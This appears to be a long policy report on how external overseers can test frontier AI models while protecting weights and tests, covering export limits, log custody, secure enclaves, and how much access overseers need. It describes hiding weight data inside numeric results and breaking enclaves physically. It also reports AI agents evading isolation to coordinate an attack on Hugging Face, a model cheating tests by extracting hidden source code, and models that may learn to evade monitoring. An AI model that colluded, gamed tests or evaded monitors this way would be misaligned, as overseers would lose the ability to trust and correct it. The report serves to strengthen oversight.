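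An overseer could follow OpenSAFELY's procedure by testing code on a small public model and then sending it to the host to run on the secret one. Testing on the small model would reveal programming errors, but the small model wouldn't share the secret model's faults, so the overseer couldn't use it to work out what to investigate. The procedure therefore suits a planned test much better than an open-ended investigation.

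*Ursodeoxycholic acid and severe COVID-19 outcomes in a cohort study* notes that OpenSAFELY's developers and lead investigators can access the tables of patient records, from which names have been removed. A laboratory with a similar system would still have to trust the people who maintain it.

### One large secret

Limits on export size are far more useful for protecting model weights than medical records, because a single patient's record can do harm if it leaks, whereas a thousandth of a model's weights is close to worthless. Under the daily limit of 50 megabytes used in earlier examples, somebody could export ten five-character diagnosis codes for each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants (25 megabytes) in a day, but would need 400 days to export a model compressed to 20 gigabytes.

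On the other hand, a reviewer can recognise a leak of medical data more easily than a leak of weights. A table with one row per patient looks wrong, and statisticians have simple rules, such as withholding any count below ten. Pieces of weights are harder to spot because they are numbers, like many of an overseer's legitimate results.

Suppose an overseer exports 100,000 test scores, each with 16 digits. A malicious program could replace the last ten digits of each score with data from the weights, and the file would look normal. Ten digits can hold about 33 bits, so the file would carry roughly 0.4 megabytes of hidden data. The thief would need about 48,000 such files to export the compressed model. The host could remove these ten digits by rounding each score to three digits, which would rarely affect a finding.

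Transcripts are harder to clean. The 500 transcripts in the earlier two-week review contain about a million words, which would take one person 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or more than eight working days. A host could read a sample and check the rest automatically. *DataSHIELD* describes software for health data that builds disclosure checks into the analysis, so no person has to approve each result. The equivalent for weights would be to allow only certain file types, round the numbers and cap the total size.

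### Clean rooms and clean teams

Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on site, but think this isn't feasible for now because states may see foreign inspectors as spies and no international body has authority over inspections. They therefore propose remote access in which each person's role determines what they can do, with isolated networks, limited bandwidth and tamper-evident logs. They also want contracts with clear penalties for disclosure, but warn that these must not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

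Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, borrow two arrangements from company mergers. A clean room is an isolated place, physical or digital, for examining confidential information. A clean team is a group that can see the information but stays out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. A company considering taking over a rival might let a clean team study the rival's prices without sharing them with its own sales managers.

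An evaluator that tests models from three rival developers could have a separate clean team for each. This would make it harder for one developer's methods to reach another, but the evaluator would need perhaps 15 specialists when five might otherwise be enough. No single specialist would work on all three models and be able to notice a fault they share.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving auditors monitored devices and having different people audit different parts of a company. But they also want auditors to assess the company as a whole, because someone who judges one component in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion. To do that with a divided audit, a lead auditor would have to combine the findings, and would then be the most valuable target for recruitment or hacking.

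Some contributors to these proposals have an interest in the outcome because they work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out such audits. But the proposed controls would also restrict auditors. Gomez and colleagues, who write about a company's own auditors, likewise reserve clean rooms for technical specialists who need to see weights, and would let generalists read only policies and other records. As an example of limited access in practice, they cite Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in which OpenAI capped the rate at which Apollo could read the models' hidden reasoning.

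Brundage and colleagues add that the environment should prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests, a requirement that most security proposals leave out.

### What a developer learns from the logs

Suppose an overseer sends 200 prompts asking a model to compare its developer's products with a competitor's, then examines the activations for each answer. Anyone who reads the session log can tell that the overseer suspects bias. The developer could then train the model to answer those prompts fairly before the next round of tests, without removing the bias elsewhere.

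Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators therefore need privacy as much as developers do. They define the problem with sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other party, with D for the developer and E for the evaluator. They have a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

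P(D) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(D)

The first might contain the model's architecture, which the evaluator needs and the developer wants to hide. The second might contain the record of the evaluator's tests, which the developer wants to see to confirm that the evaluator is following the rules.

Evaluators have other reasons to hide their tests. If test questions enter a model's training data, the model may score well only because it has seen them. This could happen by accident if the developer's systems automatically collect prompts for training. Questions about weapons or hacking may also contain dangerous or classified information that the developer's staff may not be cleared to read.

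Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Official tests followed a known procedure, so the company's software could detect them from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and other signs. It weakened the emission controls at other times. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI developer would find cheating easier than Volkswagen did, because it usually knows when a test is happening and still controls the system.

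In 2025 evaluators mostly used interfaces that developers ran, so they had to trust any promise by the developers not to record their tests. Some developers offered customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether evaluators received it or could verify it. Because of this risk, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their most secret puzzles off the company's servers.

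There are good reasons to let the developer watch evaluators work. The developer may know best how to test its own model. After an early audit by ARC (now METR), Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. The public also has an interest in whether evaluators do good work, which Bucknall and colleagues would address partly by accrediting evaluators.

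Developers should eventually learn about faults so they can fix them, but overseers can hold back some tests to check whether a repair is genuine. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of 1,000 prompts, and the overseer shows the developer half of the prompts. After the repair, the model misbehaves on 2% of that half but still on 10% of the hidden half. The difference is far too large to be chance, and suggests that the repair works mainly on the prompts the developer saw. If the overseer runs the hidden half on a server whose logs the developer can read, however, the developer can see those prompts too, and they can no longer serve as a hidden test.

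### Who holds the logs, and when they open them

A separate custodian could hold the logs and investigate alerts. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that can see all of the evaluation, but expect developers to resist giving up control. Northern Ireland's official statistics agency provides a partial model. According to *Administrative Data Research Northern Ireland (ADR NI)*, it divides its work between two units with separate managers, networks and premises, so that nobody can see both the identities of the people in a dataset and the information about them. Similarly, a custodian's security staff could read overseers' logs without having access to the weights, while the developer's staff would have access to the weights but not the logs.

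This arrangement makes attacks harder to recognise, because the custodian knows the developer's systems less well than the developer's security team does, and that team can't connect an overseer's odd behaviour with a break-in elsewhere on its network. The custodian's staff also become insiders with access to transcripts and test methods. If the tests run on the developer's own machines, the developer may be able to copy them from the machines' memory before they reach the log. To prevent this, the custodian would have to run the machines, or special hardware would have to hide the tests from the developer.

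Another option is for the developer to receive the logs after a delay, for instance when the overseer has published its findings. OpenSAFELY has a similar rule, under which researchers may keep their code private while they develop it, but must publish it within 12 months of first running it on real data. The danger is that a thief could finish before the developer reads anything. A laboratory can limit this danger by making sure that

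days of delay × daily limit on outgoing data < smallest copy worth stealing

With a limit of 50 megabytes a day, at most 4.5 gigabytes could leave during a 90-day delay, less than a quarter of the compressed 20-gigabyte model. Delay also protects each test only once, because the developer can prepare for that test after reading the logs.

The developer could instead receive immediate alerts that show only how much data each overseer sends out and where it goes. Because weights are large, these alerts would preserve most of the protection against theft while revealing little about the tests. They are probably the best compromise for a developer worried mainly about its weights. They do much less to protect training methods, which may fit on one page. The developer also couldn't tell an overseer who is testing a model's hacking skills from one who is using them against a real company.

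Even these figures can hint at the kind of test being run, for example through a sudden burst of short requests. Tlaie and Farrell propose adding random noise to usage statistics, which also makes small thefts harder to detect. If the noise is typically ten megabytes a day, a thief who takes five megabytes a day would go undetected on any one day. Over 100 days, the thief would take 500 megabytes, but independent daily errors would largely cancel out, leaving a typical total error of about 100 megabytes. The developer would probably notice by then, when the thief had 2.5% of the compressed model.

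Finally, the host could encrypt the detailed logs and open them only after an incident. This gives overseers the most privacy, and the prospect of an investigation may still deter them. But the records can't help stop a theft in progress. Someone also has to notice the incident. UK Biobank's data turned up on a public marketplace, whereas a state that stole a model could use it in secret for years.

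The custodian could reduce this weakness by opening a random 5% of sessions. If an overseer broke the rules in ten sessions, there would be a 40% chance that the custodian opened at least one of them. The drawback is that the custodian, though not the developer, would see 5% of the tests.

The parties must also agree on who can open the rest of the records. If the developer can do so by declaring an incident, it can easily read the tests. The host could split the key among the developer, the overseer's organisation and the custodian. If any two can open the records, the developer only needs to persuade the custodian. If all three must agree, the overseer's organisation can block an investigation when it has something to hide, so the agreement would need to let a court or arbitrator overrule a refusal.

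## Secure enclaves that hide the model from testers and the tests from developers

Whoever runs the machines in a monitored research environment can usually read the overseer's tests. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware protects even from the machine's operator. If a developer loads a model's weights into an enclave and an evaluator loads test questions into the same one, the model can answer the questions without either side seeing what the other loaded.

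### How an enclave evaluation works

An enclave hides data by encrypting it. The processor creates a temporary key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

Encryption alone wouldn't protect the evaluator, because the program inside the enclave could send the questions to the developer. Both sides therefore need to know which program is running. They find out through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware. The chip calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key from the factory. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

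*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two organisations can use PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, to build an evaluation on these functions.

1. The developer can provide a mock model with the same inputs and outputs but no real weights. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test code.
2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but can't see inside.
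3. The chip produces its attestation. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. The statement also includes a random number that the side checking it has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.
4. Each side sends its code, along with its weights or questions, through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
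5. Both sides review the code. Nothing runs until both approve it.
6. The enclave runs the code, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

A matching fingerprint shows that the expected program is running, but not that the program is safe. If its source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can read the code, rebuild the program and confirm that the fingerprints match.

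Each side may also want to keep some of its code secret. PySyft lets them redact those parts, and software in the enclave checks that the redacted code uses only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data over a network.

### Whom each side must still trust

The guarantee that Trask and colleagues offer still requires trust, and they don't claim otherwise. It fails if the company that runs the machine and the company that made the chip collude against a user, and it also depends on several other parties.

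| Trusted party | What could go wrong | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | It could sign a false attestation or lose control of its keys | Little; outsiders can't inspect its lowest-level software |
| Operator of the machine | It could attack the hardware physically | Guards, cameras or a neutral operator |
| Authors of the enclave's software | A flaw could let data out | Public code that anyone can inspect and rebuild |
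| Attestation service | It could approve a false attestation | Each side can check the signature itself |
| The other side | Its hidden code could put secret data into the result | The list of permitted operations and a cap on the result's size |

Secure enclaves require trust in the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who holds the manufacturer's signing keys could produce a valid attestation for software that never ran, without having the chip. This would be awkward for a joint international laboratory, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks states would probably not accept relying only on vendors from one country.

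### Two pilots

Evaluators have tried the method with two AI developers.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's own models | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Evaluator | Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute | The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
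| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Private prompts about harmful requests |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 graphics processor on Microsoft's cloud | NVIDIA H100 graphics processor on Google's cloud |
| Hidden from the evaluator | The weights | The weights and some of the code |
| Hidden from the developer | The questions | The prompts and the model's answers |
| Visible to the other side | All the code and the model's architecture | The model's answers, which AVERI decrypted and graded |

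Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that the 2024 evaluation took under two hours. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, put the whole process at 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call and the test had only five rows of data.

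Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions into the model, but not the questions. In a real evaluation, this code could reveal a good deal about the evaluator's methods. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Because the model and the dataset were already public, the pilot tested the procedure but couldn't show that either organisation would trust an enclave with a real secret.

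The 2026 pilot did involve real secrets. Google announced it in August, and Trask and colleagues describe it in a technical paper. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that MLCommons keeps such prompts in reserve so it can rotate them. If an enclave keeps them secret, evaluators can use the same prompts on the next model. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

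Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says Google cannot see the model's responses either. The technical paper is more cautious. The team found it too hard to run Gemini using only public software, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against the permitted list. Outsiders also can't fully rebuild the operating system that Google supplied for the enclave, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

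Google therefore made the model, wrote the uninspected code, ran the machine and vouched for what was running on it. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot protected the prompts well against accidents, such as Google's systems collecting them for training, but much less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. It protected the weights better than the prompts, because AVERI never controlled the machine.

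The pilot may also have revealed an upper limit on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's parameter count, which Google hasn't published. The H100 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so if all the weights were stored there at one byte per parameter, the model has fewer than 80 billion parameters.

Trask and colleagues don't report scores, the number of prompts or the running time, so outsiders can't judge how useful the test was. All the detailed accounts of the pilot come from organisations that took part in it.

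### Overhead and the distance to a frontier model

Both pilots' accounts give the slowdown from a GPU enclave as less than 5%. That figure comes from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, and neither account includes a measurement from the pilot itself.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of an enclave, but on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. They ran a Llama model with eight billion parameters, each compressed to four bits to save memory.

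| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues report in their summary that the cost was 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this seems to be the figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With an enclave, the figure calculated from their prices is about 48 times. They expect that a finished version on a suitable graphics processor could reduce the overhead to about five times, still far above NVIDIA's 5%.

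Even the highest cost would be affordable for many tests. If a model wrote 1,000-token answers to 1,000 questions, the total would be $58 instead of $1.20. Speed is a bigger problem, because generating the answers would take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes. The compressed model also scored lower on a standard knowledge test, with 51.4% compared with 58.9% for the full version on the graphics processor, partly because of the compression. An evaluator who has to compress a model to fit it into an enclave is testing a somewhat different model.

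Memory is the main obstacle to running frontier models in secure enclaves. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need 13 H100s for the weights alone, and 38 if running it took three terabytes of memory. The enclave's protection would have to cover every chip and the connections between them. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of even encrypted messages between chips could reveal details of the model.

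The Confidential Computing Consortium exists to promote this technology, and its *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) claims that the technology is moving from single protected machines to whole systems and that developers already use it to protect models at frontier scale. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, says that current versions of the technology are typically unsuitable for models whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues describe large clusters as their next step, so evaluators can't yet count on testing a full frontier model this way.

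### Tests with short answers

Enclaves work best for tests that use a fixed list of questions and return a short result. The tester and the developer can review the code once and use it on many models. A government can ask the model classified questions about weapons without showing them to the developer's staff.

A short result also protects the weights. If the enclave releases only a pass or a fail for each of 1,000 questions, the result is 125 bytes. Even if the evaluator's code secretly filled every byte with part of the model, a thief would need 160 million runs to get a copy compressed to 20 gigabytes. Full transcripts can hide much more data, so they need limits like those in a monitored environment. The machine's operator can't read encrypted results but can count the bytes that leave.

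The tests can be white-box. The approved code can read activations, apply a probe and release only the scores. It can also fine-tune a temporary copy on one worked example, which was the most useful method in the sandbagging experiment, and report how the score changes. But full fine-tuning would make the memory problem worse.

Schnabl and colleagues would also publish each result in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to the fingerprint of the weights. If the developer later served customers from an enclave, each customer could check that the model answering them was the one that had passed the test. This could solve the matching problem that Britain's Huawei inspectors had. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal how the developer had changed the model between versions, which Bucknall and colleagues list as something developers may want to hide.

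Such a check can detect changes only to what the chip measures. Gloria Z cites a review of WhatsApp's enclave design by the security company Trail of Bits, which emphasised settings outside the measured software. An operator could change one of these settings to alter what a program does without changing its fingerprint.

An evaluator also has to keep every part of the test inside the enclave. If it used another company's model to grade the answers, that company would see them. AVERI avoided this by having its own staff grade Gemini's answers. A test of an AI agent would need simulated websites and computers in the enclave, since a connection to the real internet could leak both sides' secrets.

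### Investigations that change direction

Enclaves are much less suitable for open-ended work on a model's internals. Suppose an overseer finds a strange activation pattern, changes it, sees an unexpected answer and wants to look at a different layer. Each step may need new code, which both sides have to approve. If each approval took 27 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, approving 60 experiments would take 27 hours of both sides' time. If both organisations were busy and each approval took a working day, the investigation would last about three months.

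The developer could also infer what the overseer suspects from the requests, even if the prompts stayed secret. Redacting parts of the code helps hide those suspicions, but it makes the developer less likely to notice code that extracts weights.

The two sides could instead approve a general set of operations once, along with a cap on outgoing data. The overseer could then run experiments in any order without further approval, much as scientists do on NDIF. Trask and colleagues suggested in 2024 that NDIF's software, nnsight, could let an outsider propose tests without learning all of a model's architecture. Neither pilot included this kind of investigation. The developer would have to rely heavily on the cap, because a flexible set of operations gives a thief more ways to work out the weights.

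### Attacks by the owner of the machine

Today's enclaves are designed mainly to stop software attacks, such as those by a dishonest administrator or another customer on the same machine. Someone with physical access to the machine can also attach equipment to it. In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on current Intel and AMD enclaves, some of which extracted the keys that sign attestations. Both companies responded that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks.

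This position is reasonable for most cloud customers, because a cloud company has guards and cameras and would lose a great deal of business if customers learned it had attacked them. In an AI evaluation, however, the developer may own the machine and have a strong interest in the result. The developer can keep its own staff and outsiders away from the hardware, but the evaluator has no such protection from the developer itself.

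A developer that broke its own enclave could read the test questions. It could also use a stolen signing key to present a valid attestation for the approved software while running something else, such as a program that records every prompt or a better-behaved model. The evaluator would probably not notice. Gloria Z considers some physical attacks relatively easy for a state that wants to cheat on a treaty. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly judges that attestation is probably not enough by itself when a well-resourced opponent controls the data centre.

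If the evaluator owned the machine, the weights rather than the tests would be at risk from a physical attack. The developer has the better claim to keep the machine, because leaked weights can't be recovered, whereas a leaked test can be replaced at some expense. A neutral data centre might satisfy both sides if each could inspect the hardware and seal the cabinet. This would bring back some of the burden of a reading room, though evaluators wouldn't have to travel for every test.

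Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same evaluation on enclaves from several manufacturers. Suppose there are three enclaves, each with a 2% chance of having been secretly broken. If the breaks are independent and the evaluator accepts only results on which all three agree, the chance that a cheat could forge all three is 0.0008%. But the weights and questions are now in three places, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises from 2% to 5.9%. The method is therefore useful for confirming results but a poor way to keep the weights and questions secret.

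Other attacks need no physical access. Programs on the same machine can sometimes infer an enclave's secrets from timing, power use or patterns of memory access. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with updates, so evaluators should refuse any attestation that lists outdated firmware.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could also break the signatures that widely used Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips put on their attestations. Newer American signature standards are designed to resist quantum computers, but these chips use an older kind of signature.

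If someone could forge these signatures, they could make an ordinary computer look like an enclave, and both sides might send it their secrets. The forgery would not necessarily expose data inside a genuine enclave, because memory encryption uses a different kind of cryptography.

### Chips built for verification

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware for parties who don't trust each other or the machine's owner. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks and encrypts everything going in and out. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including its signing key, and could permanently disable the chip.

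The design would be public so that every state could inspect it. The devices could also communicate securely with each other to verify a calculation spread over many chips. The design would address current enclaves' vulnerability to physical attacks and the difficulty of protecting a model too large for one chip.

A developer could encrypt a model so that only particular devices could run it. Each member state of a joint laboratory could then keep the model in its own country without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. This would make giving every member a copy much less dangerous, as long as the devices stayed secure. However, each state would own its device and could spend years trying to break into it.

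Control over the rules that the devices enforce could belong to anyone from a single owner to a set of states that must agree. The devices could also be designed to stop working unless they received regular updates, for example every three months. The updates would help fix security flaws, but whoever controlled them could shut down another country's computers.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security. States would need to monitor the factories too, because a public design doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it. Existing open chip designs, such as OpenTitan, cover security components and are much simpler than an AI processor.

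Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust a chip, because they let a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. Producing these proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, although *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years. The proofs alone also don't hide the test, since the developer would normally need to see the question to run the model and produce the proof.

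## Whether an overseer can do the job with less access than a researcher

A researcher improving a model has to change it, compare many versions and try new methods. An overseer has to check whether the developer's account of the model is true. The two jobs overlap, but a laboratory that gives both people the same access may be accepting a risk of theft to provide abilities the overseer seldom uses.

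### The case for narrower access

Much of an overseer's work consists of trying to disprove a developer's claims, such as the claim that its model can't help an amateur build a biological weapon. This requires a fixed version of the model, a way to bring out hidden abilities, and enough time. The training code and the right to build a better model would add little. Hurel and colleagues list three functions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives to outside assessors: confirming that the developer's own evaluations are sound, testing its claims by independent methods, and adding to its capacity. The third comes closest to a researcher's job, but a developer can also add capacity by hiring more researchers.

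Overseers also need access for less of the year than researchers do. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If one developer released models at that pace and an overseer spent 20 business days on each, the overseer would need a login for about 66 business days a year, roughly a quarter of the working year.

Overseers also don't usually need to take away a copy of the weights. The tests described earlier for hidden objectives, concealed abilities and weak safeguards can all run on hosted weights, and their results are mostly text.

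A security failure at METR shows the value of keeping an evaluator's access narrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves took one of METR's API keys (a password that programs use) and ran up usage worth about $600,000 over three weeks. The key worked only for public models, which any customer could pay to use, and METR found no evidence that the thieves had reached sensitive information. A theft of weights from METR's own server would have been far worse, because nobody can disable a stolen copy the way they can cancel a key.

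According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the organisation's researchers can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to access.

This argument's weakness is that it limits the overseer to checking the developer's claims, because a developer can honestly report every test it ran without having run the most important one.

### The case for equal access

A developer that wants to mislead an overseer can choose which version of the model to show, which results to share and which tools to offer. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible at present. An overseer with narrow access can therefore say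 that a model passed certain tests, but can't say much about whether the developer set up those tests fairly.

Narrow access also works best for questions that somebody thought of in advance. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, began exchanging messages through a store of software packages. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An access agreement written in June is very unlikely to have listed the package store for inspection.

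An overseer whose tools are weaker than the developer's can find only what the developer could have found already, but developers overlook a good deal that they could find. OpenAI had full access to its own systems but didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outside reviewers seem to be very useful even without better tools, and some have found problems despite having limited access. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it announced a similar result at OpenAI, after three weeks' work by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

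An overseer with the same access as a researcher wouldn't normally get a copy of the weights. RAND's advice to keep weights on a few monitored servers applies to researchers too. At a laboratory that followed this advice, both would have hosted access with permission to run arbitrary code. The disagreement is about that permission and about access to training records and internal logs.

### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

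METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists eleven of its model evaluations since the start of 2025. METR carried out eight in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models with public weights, so METR didn't need anyone's permission.

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) could query the final model and a "railfree" version, read the model's raw reasoning, and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

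| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A copy of the weights would have helped little, because the problems were with the tests and the model's tendency to exploit them. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR still judged that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art, but based that judgment partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

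METR described another limit that better tests wouldn't remove. It found the model's open misbehaviour mildly reassuring, since a developer that catches cheating would probably catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved less, it might have improved or might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that an ordinary evaluation before release can't show which, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". Those systems would presumably include monitoring and training records, which an overseer could study without access to the weights.

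Earlier reviews also depended on the developer's word. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 weren't misleading. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, which an evaluator can hardly establish from outputs.

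Security doesn't explain every restriction. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review its tests of whether criminals could make gpt-oss-120b dangerous by fine-tuning it. METR (2025) examined the methods and results. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR made 17. OpenAI was preparing to publish the model's weights, so it had little to fear from a leak, and the limits on the review seem to have had more to do with the release schedule than with security.

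Anthropic has shared documents as well as models, and in 2026 it gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage (METR, 2026). METR's separate *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on whether the model could automate research, notes that Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. An overseer who wanted to challenge that judgement would do better to read the survey than to inspect the model's activations.

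Governments have had uneven access to models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how British government researchers once received models at several stages of development, along with internal security information and data from the safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the AI Security Institute test it first, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. Anthropic restricted both models to selected American organisations, and it remains unclear why it treated them differently. The institute's access to each new model depended on the company's consent.

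None of these evaluators said that lacking a copy of the weights stopped them. They lacked time, records, reliable tests or an invitation. This is only moderate support for giving overseers narrower access to the weights, because METR specialises in testing behaviour and might not notice what it could have learned from the model's internals. But the same evidence favours the case for equal access when it comes to information and independence.

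Confidentiality terms can limit what an overseer reports. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under such an agreement, giving an overseer more access also lets the developer suppress more of the report. Wider access therefore needs to come with a stronger right to publish findings, or at least to share them with a regulator.

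### Narrow by default, wider on a trigger

A laboratory doesn't have to choose one level of access for every review. It could give overseers narrow hosted access by default and open further rights when something specified in advance happens. Charnock and colleagues tie their access levels partly to how far a new model's capabilities have jumped, and Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents and new releases to prompt fresh reviews. Sensible triggers would include:

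- a serious incident involving the model
- a large jump in capability
- results that the overseer and the developer can't reconcile
- signs that the model is hiding an ability or objective
- a refusal by the developer to supply information that the overseer needs

On 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed what access investigators should get after a serious incident. The next day, OpenAI brought in two METR staff and a Redwood researcher to investigate. The proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, called for considerably broader access than they received.

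| METR's proposal | What the investigators received |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | OpenAI models through an API, but not the main model in the attack |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with the fuller set arriving on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to questions from OpenAI staff |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Earlier incidents from training were out of scope |

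The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It also supplied computing credits worth about $400,000. METR thought the broader data greatly strengthened the report. Access widened as questions arose, but OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions, and decided whether to allow each return visit.

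Giving overseers the same access as researchers would not have solved the biggest problem in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either, according to a passage that readers quoted in the paper's LessWrong discussion. One reader objected that this model accounted for 95% of the activity. After an incident, overseers may need more access than researchers have, even if only for a few days in a guarded room. An agreement should therefore require the developer to preserve the model and its logs in a usable state as soon as a triggering event occurs.

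Triggers also work only if somebody notices them. At least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible, and a model that conceals its faults well might never set off a trigger. A laboratory could partly address this by giving each release a random one-in-ten chance of a wider review, which would make the chance of at least one such review over ten releases 65%.

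Who decides whether a trigger has occurred matters as much as the list of triggers. A developer has a reason to say that nothing serious has happened, while an overseer is tempted to say that something has, since more access makes the job easier and a leak would mostly hurt other people. METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

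A panel independent of the overseer and the developer would be better placed to decide whether the overseer needs more access. It could include security specialists and people who understand the tests, and it would need to rule within a few days and set an expiry date for the extra rights. The developer could argue for a safer form of access, such as a reading room, but couldn't veto the investigation. In a joint laboratory, the founding agreement could create such a panel, preferably without giving every member state a veto.

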